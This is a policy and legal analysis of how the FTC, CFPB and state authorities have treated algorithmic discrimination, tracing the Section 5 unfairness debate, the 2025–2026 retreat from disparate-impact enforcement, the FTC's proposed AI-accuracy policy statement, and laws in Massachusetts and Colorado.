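In April 2023, the FTC joined the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in a statement that existing laws apply to automated systems. The statement created no new duties for companies. Its position was also the main argument of the 2016 report, but it now had the backing of agencies that enforce civil rights laws the FTC does not. The four agencies also warned about unrepresentative data and historical bias, which the first two of the report's four questions had covered. Such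 warnings were so common by 2023 that the overlap does not show that the agencies drew on the report.

### The case for using Section 5

The unfairness test is based on injury and does not require intent. In her 2020 speech, Slaughter said that discriminatory outcomes continue even though companies may not intend to discriminate, and that the FTC could use its unfairness power against such outcomes. The following year, in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, she classified the harms algorithms can cause and proposed a course for the agency to follow.

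In a comment on the possible surveillance rule, Upturn (2022) argued that the FTC could fill gaps in civil rights laws. These laws often do not cover every company that plays a role in discrimination, they leave out many harms, and they do not require companies to take comprehensive steps to measure and correct discrimination. Upturn therefore wanted a rule that treated discrimination as an unfair practice, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

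Selbst and Barocas, whose earlier work the commissioners had quoted in 2016, made the fullest academic argument for FTC authority in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argued that the FTC could reach more areas of commerce, companies, kinds of harm and business practices than discrimination law can. For instance, the FTC could pursue the company that sold a biased hiring tool as well as the employer that used it. They also proposed an alternative to rulemaking, an enforcement-led approach based on the agency's regulation of data security (Berkman Klein Center, 2022). In data security cases, the FTC typically asks whether a company took reasonable precautions. It asked a similar question about Rite Aid's use of facial recognition a year later, though the similarity doesn't prove that the article influenced the case.

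### The case against

Phillips objected mainly that Congress bans discrimination explicitly when it means to. Civil rights statutes name the groups they protect and the settings they cover, such as housing or employment, but Section 5 does neither. Phillips argued that the majority's theory would let the FTC sue a music service because its algorithm recommended more men than women, or a dating service because it let users choose partners by religion. He thought Congress had left the "gaps" in civil rights law on purpose.

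The argument resumed in August 2024, when the FTC accused Coulter, an Arizona car dealer, of charging Latino customers nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-ons than similar white customers. The agency again brought claims under both ECOA and Section 5. Holyoak, a Republican, called the Section 5 count superfluous and warned that fear of liability for statistical disparities could push businesses to consider race in everyday decisions. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, replied that she had not identified which part of the unfairness test the case failed, and that breaking one law does not give a company immunity under another. Their reply answers the objection about duplication, but it does not explain why Congress would have put a general ban on discrimination in a law that never mentions it.

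Ferguson (2024) went further in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He rejected the Section 5 count and supported the ECOA count only "with some reservation", because he was not sure that even ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Khan and colleagues answered that every court to consider the question had accepted such claims. If Ferguson were right, the 2016 report's warning to the zip code lender would lose its legal basis.

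### One pricing algorithm under the unfairness test

The disagreement over Section 5 matters most where no credit law applies. Suppose an online store's algorithm sets prices by zip code and has no information about race. Black customers together pay $1.2 million a year more than they would under a single price, and all other customers together pay $2 million a year less.

Under the majority's approach, the $1.2 million is a substantial injury. Customers cannot easily avoid it if they don't know what others are paying, though the store would argue that they can shop elsewhere. The last step is to weigh the benefits. In Coulter, Khan and colleagues asked whether there was any benefit in charging Latino customers more than similar white ones. If the FTC asks the same question about the store's Black customers, the answer is probably no, which would make the algorithm unfair.

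Phillips objected to this step, which he said "mistakes the impact for the conduct". The store's practice is pricing by zip code, and the racial disparity is one of its effects. If the FTC weighs the whole practice, the $2 million that other customers save outweighs the $1.2 million, and the algorithm passes. Phillips has the better reading, since the statute applies the test to an "act or practice". His objection is weaker if a company uses race as an input, because then the practice itself is charging people differently by race.

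Suppose instead that the other customers save only $800,000. The costs exceed the benefits, so the FTC could find the algorithm unfair even if the store had a legitimate business reason for it and no less discriminatory method would work. Under a typical disparate-impact statute, the store would win on those facts. Phillips considered it a serious problem that the FTC could condemn conduct that civil rights law permits. But the agency would not need a theory of discrimination in this version, because it could argue, as it did against Rite Aid, that the practice does consumers more harm than good. The theory matters most in the first version, where consumers as a whole gain but one group loses, yet it fits the unfairness test least well there.

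### The Texas ruling

In 2023, a federal district court in Texas ruled on a similar claim by the CFPB. The agency had announced in March 2022 that it considered discrimination an unfair practice and would examine financial companies for it. Its authority over unfair practices comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, in which Congress used language from the FTC's statute.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*, the court held that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. As Holyoak recounts, it reasoned that Dodd-Frank deals with unfairness and discrimination in separate sections, and that the unfairness section does not mention discrimination, protected classes or disparate impact. The court also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. Selbst and Barocas had anticipated both arguments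 in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, whose table of contents lists a section on each.

The ruling did not bind the FTC, and the CFPB appealed. Its point about separate sections also applied only to Dodd-Frank. But the two agencies' unfairness provisions are nearly identical, so a judge who accepted the rest of the reasoning would probably have ruled against the FTC too.

The FTC did not put its Section 5 discrimination theory before a judge in a contested case in these years. Passport and Coulter both settled. The day after the Coulter statements, Holyoak (2024) pointed out that the complaint against Asbury, another car dealer group, contained no Section 5 discrimination count. The FTC had filed that case for trial before an administrative judge, according to JD Supra. Ferguson called the difference between the two cases an example of "a dangerous trend", Auto Remarketing's *From the editor*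 reported. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) defended the theory, arguing that it was common sense that charging people of color more for the same goods is unfair. The Commission abandoned the theory in August 2026, according to CBT News' *FTC ends disparate-impact discrimination claims, revises dealer compliance obligations* (2026).

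## The federal reversal and the role of the states, 2025–2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and made Andrew Ferguson chairman of the FTC. By December 2026, the agency had abandoned the 2016 report's view that a lender can violate ECOA without meaning to discriminate, and it had ruled out discrimination claims under Section 5. It still enforced the FCRA against automated screening tools and said it would pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA. It had also proposed treating some undisclosed corrections for bias in AI systems as deception. Some states kept broader rules.

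### Deleted guidance

In March 2025, WIRED reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 posts from its website, most of them published while Lina Khan was chair. According to Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*, they included business guidance and explanations of the agency's privacy lawsuits. WIRED, as quoted by Common Dreams, described the loss as "four years' worth of business guidance blogs". That period includes April 2021, when Jillson wrote that Section 5 covers the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. The FTC therefore probably removed her post, though neither Gizmodo nor Common Dreams names it. Smith's 2020 post and the 2016 report predate the material WIRED described.

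WIRED reported in October that three more AI posts had disappeared in August and September. Nana Bianca's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* quotes one from January 2025, which listed "perpetuating illegal discrimination" among the harms AI can do. Another argued for AI models that anyone can download and inspect. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* points out that the Trump administration also favored this policy. Disagreement over policy therefore doesn't explain every deletion.

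Removing the posts did not change the law, but the FTC had used them to explain its position on biased algorithms in language a small company could follow.

### The end of disparate-impact enforcement

On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability as low a priority as they could. He argued that such liability practically forces businesses to consider race and engage in "racial balancing" to avoid ruinous lawsuits. The zip code lender, for example, might protect itself by adjusting its decisions until it approves Black and white applicants at the same rate. It would then be deciding by race, which civil rights law is supposed to prevent.

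Disparate-impact law allows a lender to defend a rule that produces unequal rates on grounds of business need. The FTC argues in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that this defense offers little protection in practice, because cautious companies behave as if it did not exist. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the statement to August 7, 2026. The FTC bases its argument largely on legal commentary and separate opinions by Supreme Court justices rather than data on how lenders behave.

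The FTC had begun to retreat a year earlier. In July 2025, it dropped the ECOA discrimination count from its case against Asbury, the car dealer group that had refused to settle. The commissioners explained that they had no evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only on a disparate-impact theory, which the president's order ruled out.

The CFPB then changed the ECOA rules for all lenders. Its final rule of April 22, 2026 deleted the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B and stated that ECOA does not provide for such a test. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted lending programs that for-profit companies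 design for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21.

The legal argument depends on a test from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court housing case. Under this test, a statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of an action, not only the state of mind behind it, and that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act met the test because it forbids a company to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on prohibited grounds, which describes a result. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, and has no similar phrase about results. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the CFPB that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

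This is the administration's strongest point. Some district courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but the FTC observed that none had applied the 2015 test and that no appeals court had settled the question. The main evidence against the administration's position is congressional material from 1976, which regulators had relied on for decades. The FTC gave that material little weight because Congress had written the key words two years earlier.

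The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued over the rule on May 27, 2026. The plaintiffs include a business that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Smith had recommended that kind of testing in 2020. The plaintiffs argue that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the bureau had no power to remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

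In August, the FTC also agreed to relax some compliance duties in its settlements with Passport and another car dealer, Napleton, and with a person formerly associated with Coulter. It criticized estimating race from surnames and addresses as one of several "dodgy statistical methodologies", though Upturn had considered the method useful for finding overall disparities. But a lender that uses it to compare approval rates isn't refusing anyone a loan because of their surname.

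### No discrimination claims under Section 5

The same policy statement ended discrimination claims under Section 5, including claims of intentional discrimination. The FTC mostly repeated the objections that Phillips, Holyoak and Ferguson had made in earlier cases. It also listed a little-noticed use of the theory in a January 2024 complaint against the cash-advance app FloatMe, so the agency had not used it only against car dealers.

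The 2026 statement's historical argument is less careful. Quoting Phillips, the FTC wrote that "nowhere in this long, rich history" of the unfairness power had antidiscrimination come up until the last few years. The statement does not mention the 2016 report, which the Republican Ohlhausen had voted for and which had already raised the possibility, in one tentative sentence, that the power could cover discrimination. That sentence shows that the idea predates Chopra and Slaughter, though it does not prove that the FTC had the power.

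The new policy should still allow cases like Rite Aid and IntelliVision, since neither required the FTC to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. A future Commission could also reverse the policy, because by its own terms it does not bind the agency.

### What the zip code lender now faces

In 2016, the FTC warned that a lender basing credit decisions on zip codes might be violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if an equally accurate model would narrow the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. Today, neither the FTC nor the CFPB would bring a case on those facts.

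They could still act if the lender chose zip codes to keep Black applicants out. The FTC wrote that it can "look behind the curtain" when a neutral policy hides discriminatory intent, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that unequal results may sometimes suggest such intent. The alternative model would still matter as evidence, since the lender would have to explain why it rejected an equally accurate method that excluded fewer people. But a machine-learning system may come to rely on zip codes without anyone intending it, in which case there may be no discriminatory motive to find. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* objects to the new policy because most models are not designed to discriminate and simply reflect their data and design.

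The lender's remaining risk depends on the kind of loan. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, and many states have similar laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether. For car loans, a rejected applicant who sues under ECOA would have to persuade a court that the CFPB's new reading is wrong. The FTC's own reasoning helps that applicant somewhat. The FTC dismissed the older, broader regulations because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and the same ruling applies to the new regulation.

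The report's hiring examples have a firmer legal basis. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, and no agency can repeal it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had been turned down for more than a hundred jobs sued a company whose software screens job applicants, and a federal court in California allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed.

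FCRA enforcement has survived best at the FTC. In July 2026, the agency announced a settlement with RentGrow over a tenant-screening tool that allegedly produced inaccurate results, according to the ACLU (2026). It had earlier brought a similar case against RealPage, whose tool sometimes linked prospective tenants to other people's criminal records. These cases protect people whom a company confuses with someone else, but they would not help a person whom the zip code lender judges by accurate information about the neighbors.

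### Rytr and tools that can be misused

In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order it had issued a year earlier against Rytr, an AI writing service that could draft many kinds of text, including product reviews. The Democratic majority had alleged that the service filled reviews with specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The order barred Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented. Under Ferguson, the Commission took the view that a tool is not illegal just because customers might misuse it. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

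That reasoning is compatible with the 2016 report, whose warning about fraud covered only sellers who knew, or had reason to know, of a customer's plans. Selling a general writing tool that some people might abuse does not meet that standard. It is less clear whether a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews gives the seller reason to know. The FTC could have brought a narrower case against Rytr by focusing on such customers instead of the review feature.

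The reversal fits less well with Jillson's 2021 post, which did not mention what the seller knew. But her claim was about a defect in a product, while the Rytr dispute was mainly about how customers would use one.

### Bias correction as deception

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order meant to replace a "patchwork" of state AI laws with a light national policy. He gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. His main example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which he said could force models to produce false results. The Commission voted 2–0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it released on July 1, almost four months late. The proposal was open for comment until July 31, and no final version appears to have followed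 by early December.

The FTC argued that AI companies lead customers to expect systems that try to give accurate answers and achieve users' goals. A company that secretly trains a system to pursue some other goal, in the FTC's view, deceives people who reasonably relied on that impression. Unintentional errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it has done, but a line buried in its terms of service is not enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Complying with a state law does not excuse a failure to disclose.

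For example, an employer might buy software that ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay in a job. Commuting distance improves the prediction, but the developer leaves it out for racial fairness, as one company in the 2016 report did. Under the 2026 proposal, the FTC might accuse the developer of deceiving the employer, unless the developer had clearly explained that it gave up some accuracy for fairness.

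Ferguson had used a related idea in IntelliVision, but that company had made an explicit claim about bias. In the proposal, the Commission instead infers a promise from the way companies market AI in general. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan, compares this in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* with a theory the FTC rejected decades ago in *International Harvester*. In that case, the FTC declined to treat silence about a danger as deceptive merely because the company had offered the product for sale. Moriarty also argues that a later Commission could use the broad approach to implied promises against AI companies that mishandle personal data or favor advertisers.

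The evidence about what people expect from AI is weak. The FTC cited a news article about an Anthropic study in which 91 percent of users did not fact-check the AI's output. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) replied that the study tracked only 11 of the 24 habits its researchers associated with careful use and could not detect what people checked elsewhere. It also cited a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76 percent of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. The ACLU added that reasonable customers expect a product to comply with the law, including discrimination law.

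The National Consumer Law Center also argued that testing for bias and correcting it makes AI more accurate. That is often true when the data is poor, as in the ACLU's example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favored men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. But the zip code lender may have to accept somewhat worse predictions to reduce the gap if no equally accurate alternative exists. The FTC's concern about accuracy has some merit in that case, but telling the customer about the trade-off would address it.

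Disclosure also undermines the argument that federal law overrides state law. If a developer can obey Colorado's law and avoid deception by making a disclosure to its customers, the two laws do not impose contradictory requirements. The International Center for Law & Economics wrote that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but Moriarty noted that Ferguson had called this type of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objected that an agency cannot override state law with a policy statement, especially after Congress had declined to override it. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill.

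As Moriarty explains, the proposal concerns misleading claims about an AI system, not the opinions in its answers. Some critics therefore went too far, including Free Press, which warned that the FTC could punish a company because its model included information about slavery. However, a hostile agency might blur the distinction between claims and opinions.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objected that the FTC was contradicting its own findings about the risks of AI. It cited the Rite Aid case and FTC documents from 2023 and 2024, but not the 2016 report. It also pointed out that landlords, lenders and employers use AI systems to judge many people who never use those systems themselves. Ramirez had been concerned with people in this position in 2013, whereas the FTC's proposal mainly protects customers who rely on a system's answers.

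### Massachusetts and Colorado

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not adequately tested its models for such effects. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had given inaccurate reasons for refusals. The settlement required the company to test its models for unfair results.

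Judging a borrower by their college's default rate is much like judging them by their zip code. If two applicants have the same income and credit history, but 4 percent of borrowers from the first applicant's college default and 12 percent from the second's, the second applicant may pay more because of what other students did. This is close to what Ramirez called data determinism. The case also resembles the 2016 report's account of ECOA, but both rest on lending law that is older than the report, so the resemblance does not show that Massachusetts borrowed from it.

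Under Massachusetts's consumer protection law, which Campbell also used, state courts are to be guided by federal interpretations of Section 5. Future defendants may therefore cite the FTC's new policy to argue that discrimination is not an unfair practice in Massachusetts either. But those interpretations do not bind state courts, and the FTC wrote that its August statement does not override state law.

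Colorado has moved closer to the older federal approach. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs. Companies must instead explain important decisions that automated tools materially influence and give people certain rights over those decisions. Moriarty adds that existing federal and state civil rights laws now set the standard for bias.

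Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new consumer rights to those in the FCRA. That statute is a likelier model for Colorado than anything the FTC wrote about it. The new law also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. This resembles the report's focus on sellers who know what their customers plan to do, but again there is no sign that Colorado borrowed from it.

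The FTC objected that even under the narrower law, developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may come later. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, and a stay prevents the state from enforcing either version until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, LawFuel reports. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing the detailed rules.
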